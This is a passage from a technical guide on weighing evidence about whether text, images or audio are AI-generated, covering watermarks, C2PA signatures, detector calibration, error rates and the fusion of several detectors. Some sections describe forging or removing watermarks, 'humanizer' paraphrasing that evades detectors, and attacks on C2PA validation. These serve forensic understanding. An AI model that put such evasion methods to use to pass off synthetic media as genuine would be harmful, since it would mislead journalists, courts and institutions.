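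For schemes with a formula, Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter cut-off. If the detector flags only texts with a p-value below 0.000025, its false positive rate, averaged over all keys, is at most 0.000025. At most 1 key in 200 can then have a rate above 0.5%, because otherwise the average would be higher. However, the stricter cut-off makes the detector miss more marked text.

Repetition can also inflate the false-positive rate. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article about him scores a green token every time his full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. *ByteMark* (2026) tests a different watermark on human writing. With a cut-off of z = 2, the theoretical false-positive rate is 2.3%, but when the detector counted every repetition, the rate was 4.0% on German text and 5.1% on Chinese.

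A provider may give each customer a separate key to trace leaks. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the risk of a false detection grows with the number of keys. If each key has a false positive rate of 1 in a million, checking a text against 10,000 keys raises the overall rate to about 1%.

### Forged marks and innocent ones

A watermark detector tests only whether a particular provider's mark is present, even when its false positive rate is known exactly. Human work can carry a real mark, and Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) stress in *Watermarking* that whether a mark is present is a different question from whether an AI or a human wrote the text.

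Suppose a watermark has a detection rate of 90% and a chance false positive rate of 1 in a million. The likelihood ratio for a detection would be 900,000. Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 human-made items carries a detectable mark, either because someone copied it there or because the owner used an AI tool for a small edit. The likelihood ratio becomes

**0.9 / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 900**

As with laboratory errors in DNA testing, the more common source of error limits how strong the evidence can be, so making the statistical test stricter hardly strengthens it. At a base rate of 1%, accounting for the more common error lowers the posterior probability from 99.99% to about 90%.

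The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the case. Few people have a reason to forge a mark on a holiday snapshot, but someone might forge one to discredit a genuine photograph of a crime. If 1 in 20 genuine photographs in such disputes carried a forged mark, the ratio would be only 18. The figure also depends on the question being asked. A mark left by a small AI edit is a false alarm if the question is whether AI generated the whole item, but a correct detection if the rules forbid any use of AI.

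Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that text watermarks like theirs are vulnerable to "spoofing", in which an attacker produces text that falsely carries the mark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) explains that the usual guarantee against false detections doesn't prevent this, because it covers only text written independently of the key. An attacker can study marked outputs and, in some schemes, submit drafts to the detector until one is detected as marked. Honest users can also fall outside the guarantee. A student who reads a chatbot's answer and rewrites it thoroughly may keep enough of its word choices to trigger a detection, and as marked text spreads, people who never use a chatbot may pick up some of its phrasing.

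Lin and colleagues designed a watermark that is provably hard to forge. It uses a "robust" digital signature, which still verifies when the text is close to something the model wrote, whereas an ordinary signature fails if a single letter changes. Attackers can't make the robust signature verify for text that is far from all the model outputs they have seen. In one version, the detector also recovers the passage of model output from which the text derives. An instructor could compare the two to see how much the student had copied, which is far more informative than detection alone.

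So far this is a mathematical construction. It handles substituted words, but not insertions, deletions or full paraphrases, and it assumes that attackers have limited computing power. Even an unforgeable mark would not stop someone from running a genuine photograph through an AI editor to get a real mark on it, because the result would be an actual output of the AI system.

### Removing a mark

Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark quickly. In SynthID-Text, the score of each token depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token can spoil its own score and those of the next four. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if an editor replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, the share of positions that keep their signal is (1 − δ)⁵. Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the signal, and replacing 20% leaves 33%.

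The text needed for the same confidence grows with the inverse square of the share of the watermark signal that survives editing. After a 10% edit, the detector needs about 3 times as much text, and after a 20% edit about 9 times as much. The green-list scheme looks only one token back, so edits weaken it less. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if every token in a 1,000-token text starts out green and an attacker changes 200 of them in the most damaging way, z is still 6.3.

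Delbianco and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that no watermark can withstand every attacker who can judge the quality of a text and keep making small changes to it. They add that the proof doesn't make every existing watermark useless. Marks in images tend to be hardier. According to *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, guidance from the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that oversees misconduct in health research, SynthID's image mark survives most cropping, compression and even screenshots.

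### What a missing mark is worth

A missing mark is evidence of human authorship only to the extent that AI-made items would have shown one. For that, the generator must have added a mark that this detector can read, and the mark must have survived. Let coverage be the share of AI-made items that received such a mark, and let the detection rate here be the share of those marks that the detector still finds. Then:

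**P(no mark | AI) = 1 − coverage × detection rate**

Human-made items almost never show a mark, so this is also roughly the likelihood ratio for a missing mark. The table below applies it to four invented situations, each starting from a 50% probability that the item is AI-made.

| Situation | Coverage | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assorted text from the web | 40% | 80% | 0.68 | 40% |
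| Nearly all generators add marks, and few people edit | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 9% |
| Nearly all generators add marks, but users remove them | 95% | 10% | 0.91 | 48% |
| Only one generator is in question, and the text is long and unedited | 100% | 85% | 0.15 | 13% |

The first row is closest to the usual case, in which a missing mark barely changes the probability that an item is AI-made. People can run open models on their own computers without a watermark, and the public SynthID site recognises marks from only four companies. People trying to deceive can also choose a generator that adds no mark, so coverage is probably lower among deceptive items than among AI-made items in general. A missing mark is stronger evidence when the question is narrow. For example, if a student admits to using Gemini for notes but denies that it wrote the essay, coverage is close to 100%.

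More AI-generated content should carry marks in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The law exempts AI tools for standard editing that don't substantially change the user's material. A voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to watermarking free-form text of more than 200 tokens, but Delbianco and colleagues found in a simulation that, after ordinary editing, texts of about this length can be too short to support a firm conclusion.

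The same formula makes watermarks useful for estimating base rates. Suppose a music service finds marks in 12% of new songs and believes that coverage times the detection rate is 60%. About 20% of the songs are then AI-made, although nobody can tell which of the unmarked ones are. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) argues that watermarks are better suited to this job than to judging single items, and compares it to tracking a disease through wastewater. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed coverage. If the true product were 30%, the AI-made share would be 40%.

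### What a valid signature certifies

Susser and colleagues point out that a watermark should survive changes to the content, while the digital signature used in signed metadata should break. A camera or program that supports C2PA calculates a hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. It adds statements about the file's origin and signs the whole record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company or device. A validator later recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the certificate.

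If everything matches, the holder of that key signed those statements, and nobody has since changed the protected parts of the file. The check involves no statistics, and the chance of a coincidental match is negligible. But a match doesn't show that the statements are true. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain, describes the metadata as claims by an entity "who verifiably signs those claims". Someone who photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen gets a validly signed record of a camera photograph. That record is accurate, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real.

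Metadata records are easy to remove, and many platforms remove them automatically. The NSA guide recommends adding a watermark and storing a fingerprint of the image so that people can look up a lost record. Someone can also replace a record with one that makes different statements and sign it with their own certificate. The new signature will be valid, so one also has to check who signed it.

Suppose 30% of the genuine photographs that reach a newsroom have a valid camera record, and 1 in 10,000 fakes does. A valid record is then 3,000 times as likely to appear on a genuine photograph as on a fake. If forgers learn to sign their images with a camera's key, and 1 in 100 fakes has a valid record, that ratio falls to 30. The strength of a camera record as evidence therefore depends on key security, just as the strength of a watermark depends on how often marks are forged.

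### The 2026 critique of C2PA

Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one C2PA-certified validator still reported the image's signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a security analysis by researchers mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, concludes that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Its most damaging finding is that the specifications make it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A forger with a stolen key can therefore keep using it after the certificate is revoked, which undermines the basic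 promise that a validator will detect tampering.

They also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and no validator detected the change because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. This matters in a dispute over whether a picture shows yesterday's storm or an old one. They changed the GPS location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and the signature remained valid because the phone had stored the location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect. An unchanged file can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

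Some of these findings count against C2PA more than others. C2PA promises only to detect tampering with the record and the protected parts of the file, but Golaszewski and colleagues added requirements, including reliable timestamps, agreement between validators and protection of the entire file. By C2PA's standard, the altered GPS location is a known limit of the design, which allows such gaps so that people can remove private details. C2PA also made revocation checks optional because they can reveal which files someone is viewing. The researchers reply that other methods would protect privacy without these weaknesses. They say that version 2.3 of the specifications, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

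Official advice differs on how to treat a file with no record. The NSA guide says that a missing record should not automatically make an item less trustworthy, since people may leave it out for privacy or because their equipment doesn't support it. The Office of Research Integrity wants research institutions to be sceptical when submitted data lacks records. Both can be right, because the settings differ. If 30% of genuine photographs have a record and practically no fakes do, a missing record favours a fake by only 1 to 0.7, or about 1.4 to 1. If a journal requires its authors to use instruments that sign their output, and 95% of genuine files arrive with a record, a missing one favours a fake by 20 to 1. That justifies asking for the original file, though a broken upload form could explain the missing record just as well.

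## Turning a detector's score into a probability

An AI detector has no secret key to test for, so nobody can calculate in advance how often it will give human-made items high scores, and that rate has to be measured. Most detectors still display a percentage that looks like a final answer. In *86% fake*, Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon (2026) give the example of a tool that reports an "86% likelihood that this video is a deepfake", and object that such tools often ignore other explanations for the score, such as compression.

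Like the "98%" score in the earlier example, a score of 86% isn't the chance that someone used AI, because that chance also depends on the base rate. The score need not match any frequency either. Developers train a classifier to give AI-made items higher scores than human ones, and many different scales would do this equally well. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, looked for the cut-off that best separated human from AI writing in each of six genres. On a 0-to-1 scale, the best cut-off for the detector Originality.ai was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés.

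### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Suppose a detector gives a student's essay a score of 86%. To turn that score into a probability, an investigator first runs the detector on essays of known origin that resemble the student's in length, subject and type of writer, leaving out any that the developers used for training. If 20 of 1,000 human essays and 100 of 1,000 AI-written ones score between 80% and 90%, a score in that range is five times as probable for an AI-written essay as for a human one, a likelihood ratio of 5. In a class where 10% of essays are AI-written, the student's essay then has a 36% chance of being AI-written.

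A low score can also be evidence that AI wrote a text. The error rates that Jabarian and Imas report at different cut-offs imply that Originality.ai gave scores between 10% and 30% to about 5% of texts by Claude Opus 4, but to 0.16% of human texts. Scores in that range, such as "20% AI", were therefore about 33 times as common among the Claude texts as among the human ones, although the human figure is based on only about three texts.

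Wide bands like these are crude and narrow ones contain too few items, so analysts usually draw a smooth curve through each set of scores. They then divide the height of the AI curve by the height of the human curve at the observed score. One way to draw the curves is kernel density estimation, which puts a small hump at every test score and adds up the humps. This follows the data closely, but where items are scarce, the ratio can fall as the score rises.

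*Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* (Morrison and Poh, 2018) explains why forensic scientists work from a score. A model that compares voices directly may have 85,988 parameters, far too many to estimate reliably, so they treat its output only as a score. A second, much simpler model with only a few parameters then converts that score into a likelihood ratio. The conversion loses some information, because two recordings with the same score get the same ratio even if the reasons for their scores differ.

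The test items must also match the conditions of the case. If the disputed recording is a lively mobile phone call and the known one is a subdued police interview in an echoing room, the analyst needs test pairs made up of one recording of each kind.

### Logistic and isotonic calibration

Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line with the score:

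**ln(LR) = a + b × x**

Here x is the detector's score, which the analyst usually first converts to log odds, so 86% becomes ln(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8. A program then finds the values of a and b that best predict which test items are AI-made. It has to give the human and AI items equal total weight, or the test set's own base rate will end up in the ratio. Suppose the program finds a = 0.7 and b = 0.5:

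| Detector's score | Likelihood ratio | Chance of AI at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 10% |
| 86% | 5 | 36% |
| 99% | 20 | 69% |

With this detector, a score of 20% leaves the odds unchanged, and a score of 99% is much weaker evidence than 99-to-1 odds. The slope b is below 1 because the detector's raw scores are too extreme.

Isotonic calibration assumes only that a higher score is never weaker evidence for AI. The analyst sorts the test items by score and finds the share of AI items in each score range. Suppose half of the items are AI-made, and the shares in five equal groups, from lowest to highest scores, are 5%, 30%, 20%, 95% and 100%. The share falls between the second and third groups, so the analyst merges them, giving a share of 25%. Because half of the test items are AI-made, the odds of AI in each group equal its likelihood ratio. The four ratios are about 0.05,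 0.33, 19 and infinity. The last is infinite because the top group happened to contain no human items, but no finite test can justify an infinite ratio.

Neither method is best for every detector. *AgentFoX* (2026) describes a system for recognising AI-generated images that chooses among five calibration methods, including these two, for each detector it uses.

### Measuring the quality of likelihood ratios

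Researchers grade likelihood ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. They calculate a penalty for each test item, average the penalties separately for AI and human items, and take the mean of the two averages:

**Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over AI items + average of log₂(1 + LR) over human items]**

The table compares two imaginary detectors on the same four essays.

| Essay | Detector A: ratio | Penalty | Detector B: ratio | Penalty |
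|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 20 | 0.07 | 2,000 | 0.001 |
| AI-written | 5 | 0.26 | 500 | 0.003 |
| Human | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Human | 2 | 1.58 | 200 | 7.65 |
| **Cllr** | | **0.51** | | **1.91** |

Both detectors put the essays in the same order and wrongly place the second human essay on the AI side. Detector B does so with far more confidence, which pushes its Cllr above 1. A useless detector that always reported a ratio of 1 would have a Cllr of exactly 1, so anyone using detector B would do better to ignore it. Accuracy and other measures that depend only on the order of the scores would not show this difference.

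### Why a small test limits the ratio one may claim

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human-written texts. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would still get this result about one time in 20, so the test doesn't establish a rate of zero, or the infinite likelihood ratio for a flag that a zero rate would imply. Even if the detector caught every AI text, the highest ratio one could safely claim for a flag would be about 67.

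Ratios for individual scores are even harder to estimate, because the strongest evidence comes from extreme scores, where test items are rare. Morrison and Poh drew ten scores of each kind from known distributions and fitted the curves, repeating this 1,000 times. Many of the ratios were much further from 1 than the true ones. When the two groups don't overlap at all, the slope in logistic calibration becomes infinite. They remedy this by adding a few artificial data points that count equally as both kinds of item, which flattens the line and pulls every ratio towards 1.

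Another remedy, called ELUB (empirical lower and upper bounds), puts a hard cap on the ratio. Suppose a detector has perfectly separated 200 AI texts from 200 human ones. The analyst imagines that it misclassifies one more text of each kind, then checks whether using the detector would still be better than ignoring it. This depends on the user's threshold. Someone who acts only on ratios above t treats false alarms as t times as important as misses, after accounting for both the harm of each error and the base rates. Ignoring the detector means missing every AI text, which counts as a loss of 1. Using it gives a loss of 1/201 for the imagined miss and t/201 for the imagined false alarm. The total is below 1 only if t is below 200, so the analyst may not report a ratio above 200. Morrison and Poh suggest that this may be too cautious, and they dislike the sudden cut-off.

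A similar limit applies to people who need only a yes-or-no flag rather than a probability. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) sets the cut-off for flagging an image by ranking the scores of authentic images. Under its rule, capping the false positive rate at 1% requires at least 99 authentic images. With fewer, the cut-off is infinite and the detector flags nothing. The cap also holds only if future authentic images resemble those used to set the cut-off.

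### Likelihood ratios for fake images and cloned voices

*Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* applies most of these steps to images. The researchers paired real images with other real images and with fakes, scored each pair's similarity, and fitted kernel densities to the scores. At the cut-off where false alarms and misses are equally common, the error rate was 1.9%. Isotonic calibration lowered the Cllr from 0.020 to 0.013, and the researchers then applied ELUB.

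These results look excellent, but an equal error rate of 1.9% normally implies a Cllr of at least 0.038, so the two figures may come from different calculations. Also, the score measures how much two images resemble each other, while a court usually wants to know whether one particular image is fake. Similarity alone doesn't show how typical that image is of real photographs.

Results for speech are weaker. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, built five small detectors, each for one flaw of synthetic speech, such as jumps in pitch or an unnaturally smooth spectrum. They converted each score into a log-likelihood ratio and added the five ratios, which assumes that the flaws occur independently. Of the four collections they tried for calibration, only one, which pooled fakes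 from several generators, gave a Cllr below 1. Its best Cllr was 0.638, with an equal error rate of about 20%. In this experiment, the choice of calibration data mattered far more than the choice between kernel densities and normal curves, which made little difference with that collection.

The vowel measurements by Yang and colleagues did better. The best-performing vowel gave a Cllr between 0.21 and 0.44 for the six speakers, while features averaged over a whole recording gave 0.66 to 0.97. But the same vowel also partly separated two sets of genuine recordings of the same person made in different sessions, with a Cllr between 0.51 and 0.71. Some of the apparent difference between real and cloned speech may therefore come from the recording session.

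An expert can also calculate a sound likelihood ratio for the wrong question. Forensic voice examiners usually compare the hypothesis that the speaker is the suspect with the hypothesis that it is someone else, and a good clone of the suspect's voice supports the first. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), Malinka, Firc and colleagues gave a practising Czech examiner 20 recordings and said that some might be synthetic. Four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of four clones made with the commercial service ElevenLabs received 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner flagged neither as synthetic.

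In a listening test without forensic tools, the first examiner caught only 4 of 16 ElevenLabs clones but accepted all 16 genuine sentences, while a second examiner caught all 16 clones but rejected 11 of the genuine sentences. The study shows that these errors can happen, but it had too few examiners and recordings to show how often. Malinka and colleagues want laboratories to report speaker identity and synthetic origin separately, and to call the origin inconclusive unless they have validated and calibrated a detector for the conditions of the case.

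### Certifying real images instead of detecting fakes

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, from October 2026, that certifies real images instead of detecting generated ones. The program runs each image generator in a test set backwards to find the input that would come closest to producing a suspect image. It then generates an image from that input and compares the result with the original. If any generator produces a close copy, the program declines to certify the image, because anyone with that generator could have made it. If none does, the program certifies the image as real.

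In one study, researchers set the cut-off for each generator so that at most 1% of AI-generated calibration images would pass as real. They recommend this because ordinary accuracy can be misleading. One of the 20 existing detectors they tested was 93% accurate, yet it could certify almost no real images when limited to passing 1% of fakes. The best available detector's accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026.

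Better generators can reproduce more real images, so fewer real images qualify for a certificate. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 1,116 passed the cut-off for a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 passed those for generators from 2024. These figures are rough, because Hashmi and colleagues used one generator's reconstructions for all the counts, and the images probably included some AI art. They still suggest that a certificate may be weak evidence. If 2% of real images and 1% of AI-generated ones receive a certificate, having one favours authenticity by only 2 to 1. Not having one is then almost no evidence either way, since 98% of real images and 99% of AI-generated ones would be refused.

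The method also can't test private generators, because it needs access to their internal parameters. Splicing two pictures together may create an image that no tested generator can reproduce. The researchers therefore don't treat a certificate as proof of origin.

### How often text detectors are wrong

Two independent tests give error rates for the main commercial text detectors. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and matching texts by four AI models from 2024 and 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 pre-2022 passages by well-known authors and on texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranges in the table span different genres and models.

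| Texts | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 80–130 words (Jabarian and Imas) | False positives | 0.5–0.8% | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% |
| | AI texts missed | 0–2% | 0.5–7% | 0–4.5% |
| Blogs and news, 200–460 words (Jabarian and Imas) | False positives | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% |
| | AI texts missed | 0–1% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| Novels and résumés, 790–970 words (Jabarian and Imas) | False positives | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% |
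| | AI texts missed | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| Mixed genres, about 500 words (Epoch AI) | False positives | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| | AI texts missed, simple prompt | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| | AI texts missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Jabarian and Imas somewhat understate the detectors' error rates, because they chose each detector's cut-offs using the same texts on which they measured its errors. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4 but 3% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

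Average false positive rates also hide large differences between genres. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. Its false positive rate was 10% for fiction and about 1% for everything else. On texts of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, though the samples were small.

The type of writer also matters, at least for freely available detectors. *Style as a Confound* tested manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, both as written and after human editors had polished them. Among manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The paper tested no commercial detectors, so Pangram and GPTZero may or may not share this weakness.

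### How calibration fails on new material

A likelihood ratio is specific to the generators and writers in its test set. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how the arrival of new models affects detection. They took 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, had 23 model versions rewrite them, and trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

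A detector trained on the same model version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still caught at least 85% for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. If the question is whether Muse-Glimmer or a person wrote an abstract, a flag from such a detector has a likelihood ratio of about 4, though its users might expect nearly 100. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.97, so it barely changes the odds.

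The two failures came where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Retraining helped only partly, since one detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Training only on new models doesn't solve the problem either. Detectors trained on three of the newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts in the same study, but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A flag was therefore still strong evidence of AI use, while the lack of a flag was only weak evidence that a human wrote the abstract.

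The false positive rate could also change. All the human texts in these tests date from before ChatGPT or soon after its release, because researchers can be reasonably sure that people wrote them. If people who read a lot of AI text begin to write like it, the false positive rate may be higher for today's writers, and the increase will be hard to measure.

Paraphrasing also mainly increases misses. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites text to avoid detection, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts. Prompting alone can also increase misses. When Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific texts, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini.

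Neither of the two curves describes mixed authorship. An essay that is half human may get a middling score, which looks the same as uncertainty about an essay by one author. Counting "mixed" verdicts from GPTZero and Pangram as detections reduces misses in Epoch AI's imitation test, from 10% to 6% for Pangram. But it also produces more false alarms, as *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found for both detectors.

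A short fake can go undetected in a recording that is mostly genuine speech. When Malinka and colleagues replaced one sentence in four with an ElevenLabs clone, the examiner missed three of the four altered recordings. To detect such changes, a laboratory needs to test each segment separately, using likelihood ratios calibrated for short segments.

Pictures lose quality as people copy and compress them, so a detector can give very different scores to copies of one image. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) makes the conversion from score to ratio depend on measured image quality. This can correct for known kinds of damage only if the calibration images include them.

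### Estimating the base rate from flags

A detector can help to estimate the base rate, as a watermark can, but the calculation has to allow for more false positives. Suppose a university runs a detector on all its essays. If b is the share that AI wrote, flags come from two sources:

**flag rate = b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate**

Solving for b gives

**b = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)**

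Suppose the detector flags 1.5% of the essays, with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Then b is 0.5/89, or about 0.6%, so about 56 of every 10,000 essays are AI-written. The detector catches about 51 of them and also flags about 99 human essays, so about a third of the 150 flagged essays are AI-written. An essay with a likelihood ratio of 5, like the one that scored 86%, would have about a 3% chance of being AI-written in this group.

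When flags are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is actually 0.5%, b doubles to 1.1% and two-thirds of the flagged essays are AI-written. If it is 1.5%, false positives account for every flag and b is zero. A negative estimate means that the assumed false positive rate is too high for these essays, or that chance produced unusually few flags. Chance has a large effect when there are few essays. Among 1,000 essays, the expected 15 flags could easily turn out to be 8 or 24, which would put the estimate anywhere from zero to 1.6%.

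When a detector flags many items, these uncertainties matter less. Nakajima and Mizuno report that the AI conference NeurIPS screened one group of submissions with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. If Pangram falsely flagged 1% of human-written submissions, that would explain only about 8 of the 178 rejections. At the 0.02% rate it showed on scientific abstracts, false flags would probably explain none. The AI-written submissions that Pangram missed are harder to count. If it caught 90% of AI-written submissions, their true share would be about 20%, but if it caught only 45%, their share would be about 40%.

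## Combining several signals about the same item

A news photograph may come with a signed record, carry a watermark and get scores from three detectors. Each signal has its own likelihood ratio, and an editor who wants one probability has to combine them.

### The rule for two signals

If the signals are independent, the editor can multiply their ratios:

**LR(both) = LR(first) × LR(second)**

If a watermark result has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a detector flag has a likelihood ratio of 5, their joint ratio is 50, provided the two results are independent both among AI-made images and among human-made ones. Within each group, the first result must not change the probability of the second. Two accurate detectors agree on most images because both are usually right, and that doesn't make them dependent.

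The ratios for independent signals multiply, so several weak signals can together be strong evidence. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, points out that ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each are worth as much as one piece with a ratio of 10 billion. It still treats the ten weaker pieces as more incriminating. That preference makes sense for anyone who distrusts the figures, because a single mistake could invalidate the one strong piece.

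If the signals are dependent, the editor needs the probability of getting both results together:

**LR(both) = P(both results | AI) / P(both results | human)**

The combined likelihood ratio for two signals equals the first signal's ratio times the second signal's ratio among items that gave the first result. In the extreme case, where the same detector is run twice on the same file, the first result determines the second, so the second has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

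*Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009) explains that multiplying likelihood ratios across DNA markers fails when an unobserved factor other than the hypothesis affects all the markers. Heavy compression could be such a factor for photographs if it makes several detectors score genuine pictures as synthetic.

Multiplying dependent signals usually overstates the evidence, but it can also understate it. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives an example in which six DNA markers bear on whether a sample is of Samoan origin. Multiplying the six ratios gives 163, while a calculation that allows for differences between subpopulations gives 302. Something similar could happen with two detectors if one tends to wrongly flag paintings and the other night photographs. Both would then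 rarely flag the same human-made image, so their agreement would be stronger evidence than the product of their ratios indicates.

### Three detectors on 4,000 images

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested three freely available detectors, each at its default cut-off, on 2,000 images that people had posted on X as output from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and on 2,000 photographs from Flickr.

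| Result | AI images | Human images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A flags | 1,701 | 336 | 5 |
| Detector B flags | 1,582 | 110 | 14 |
| Detector C flags | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| At least one flags | 1,914 | 414 | 5 |
| At least two flag | 1,389 | 33 | 42 |
| All three flag | 130 | 0 | see below |

Multiplying the ratios for detectors A and B gives about 73, but when two detectors agreed, the ratio was only 42. The two that agree are almost always A and B, because detector C flags so few images.

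We can work out from the totals, to within a few images, how often A and B flagged the same ones. A flags 16.8% of human images and B flags 110 of them, so if the two were independent, they would share about 18 false flags. They share 32 or 33, which is too many to be explained by chance. Both flag about 1,380 of the AI images, close to the 1,345 expected if they were independent. Dependence therefore hardly changes the numerator of the joint ratio but nearly doubles the denominator.

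B flags 5.5% of all human-made images but about 10% of those that A has flagged. After a flag from A, a flag from B has a likelihood ratio of about 8 instead of 14. A likely cause is that both detectors use SigLIP2, a general-purpose image model from Google, so they may misread the same features.

The same totals give approximate ratios for every combination of results from A and B:

| A | B | AI images | Human images | Actual ratio | Ratio from multiplying |
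|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 1,378 | 33 | 42 | 73 |
| Flag | No flag | 323 | 303 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| No flag | Flag | 204 | 77 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| No flag | No flag | 95 | 1,587 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Multiplying the detectors' likelihood ratios works well here when the detectors disagree, but it overstates the evidence when they agree, which is when people feel most confident. Multiplying then gives a ratio of 73, while the observed ratio is 42. At a base rate of 1%, a ratio of 73 would put the chance that an image is AI-made at 42%, but the observed ratio puts it at 30%. The observed ratio is uncertain because it rests on 33 false flags. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 30 and 60, but 73 is too high.

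A correlation coefficient can make this kind of dependence look harmless. It is only about 0.09 for the false flags of A and B, where 1 would mean that the two detectors always give the same result. Ali reports correlations only for AI images, to find detectors that catch different fakes. Assessing the risk of false accusations requires knowing how often the detectors both wrongly flag the same human-made images.

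### Voting, fusion and networks

Requiring two of three detectors to agree is a voting rule. Ali compares it to Scots criminal law, under which the crucial facts need support from a second independent source. The rule is easy to explain and needs no training data, but it ignores which detectors flagged the item. It would disregard a flag from C alone, even though that flag is probably about as strong as agreement between A and B. A flag from C alone had a ratio of 150, though this figure is rough because it rests on one false flag.

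Requiring more detectors to agree doesn't necessarily produce demonstrably stronger evidence. All three detectors never flagged the same human image, but with 2,000 human images tested, the true rate could still be as high as 0.18%. All three flagged 6.5% of the AI images, so the test supports a likelihood ratio of only about 35 for a unanimous flag. Requiring three detectors to agree instead of two also cuts the detection rate from 69% to 6.5%.

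Logistic fusion uses the scores themselves and gives each detector its own weight. It extends the logistic calibration described earlier:

**ln(LR) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃**

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the detectors' scores. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) describes speaker-recognition software that fits the weights to items of known origin by minimising a penalty much like Cllr, so the combined result is calibrated. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) applies the method to disputed authorship, learning the weights from pairs of texts by the same author and pairs by different authors.

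The weights can absorb much of the dependence. Fitting the formula to the counts for A and B, with a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, gives a ratio of 0.061 when neither flags. A flag from A multiplies this by about 17 and a flag from B by about 42, so two flags give

**0.061 × 17 × 42 ≈ 44**

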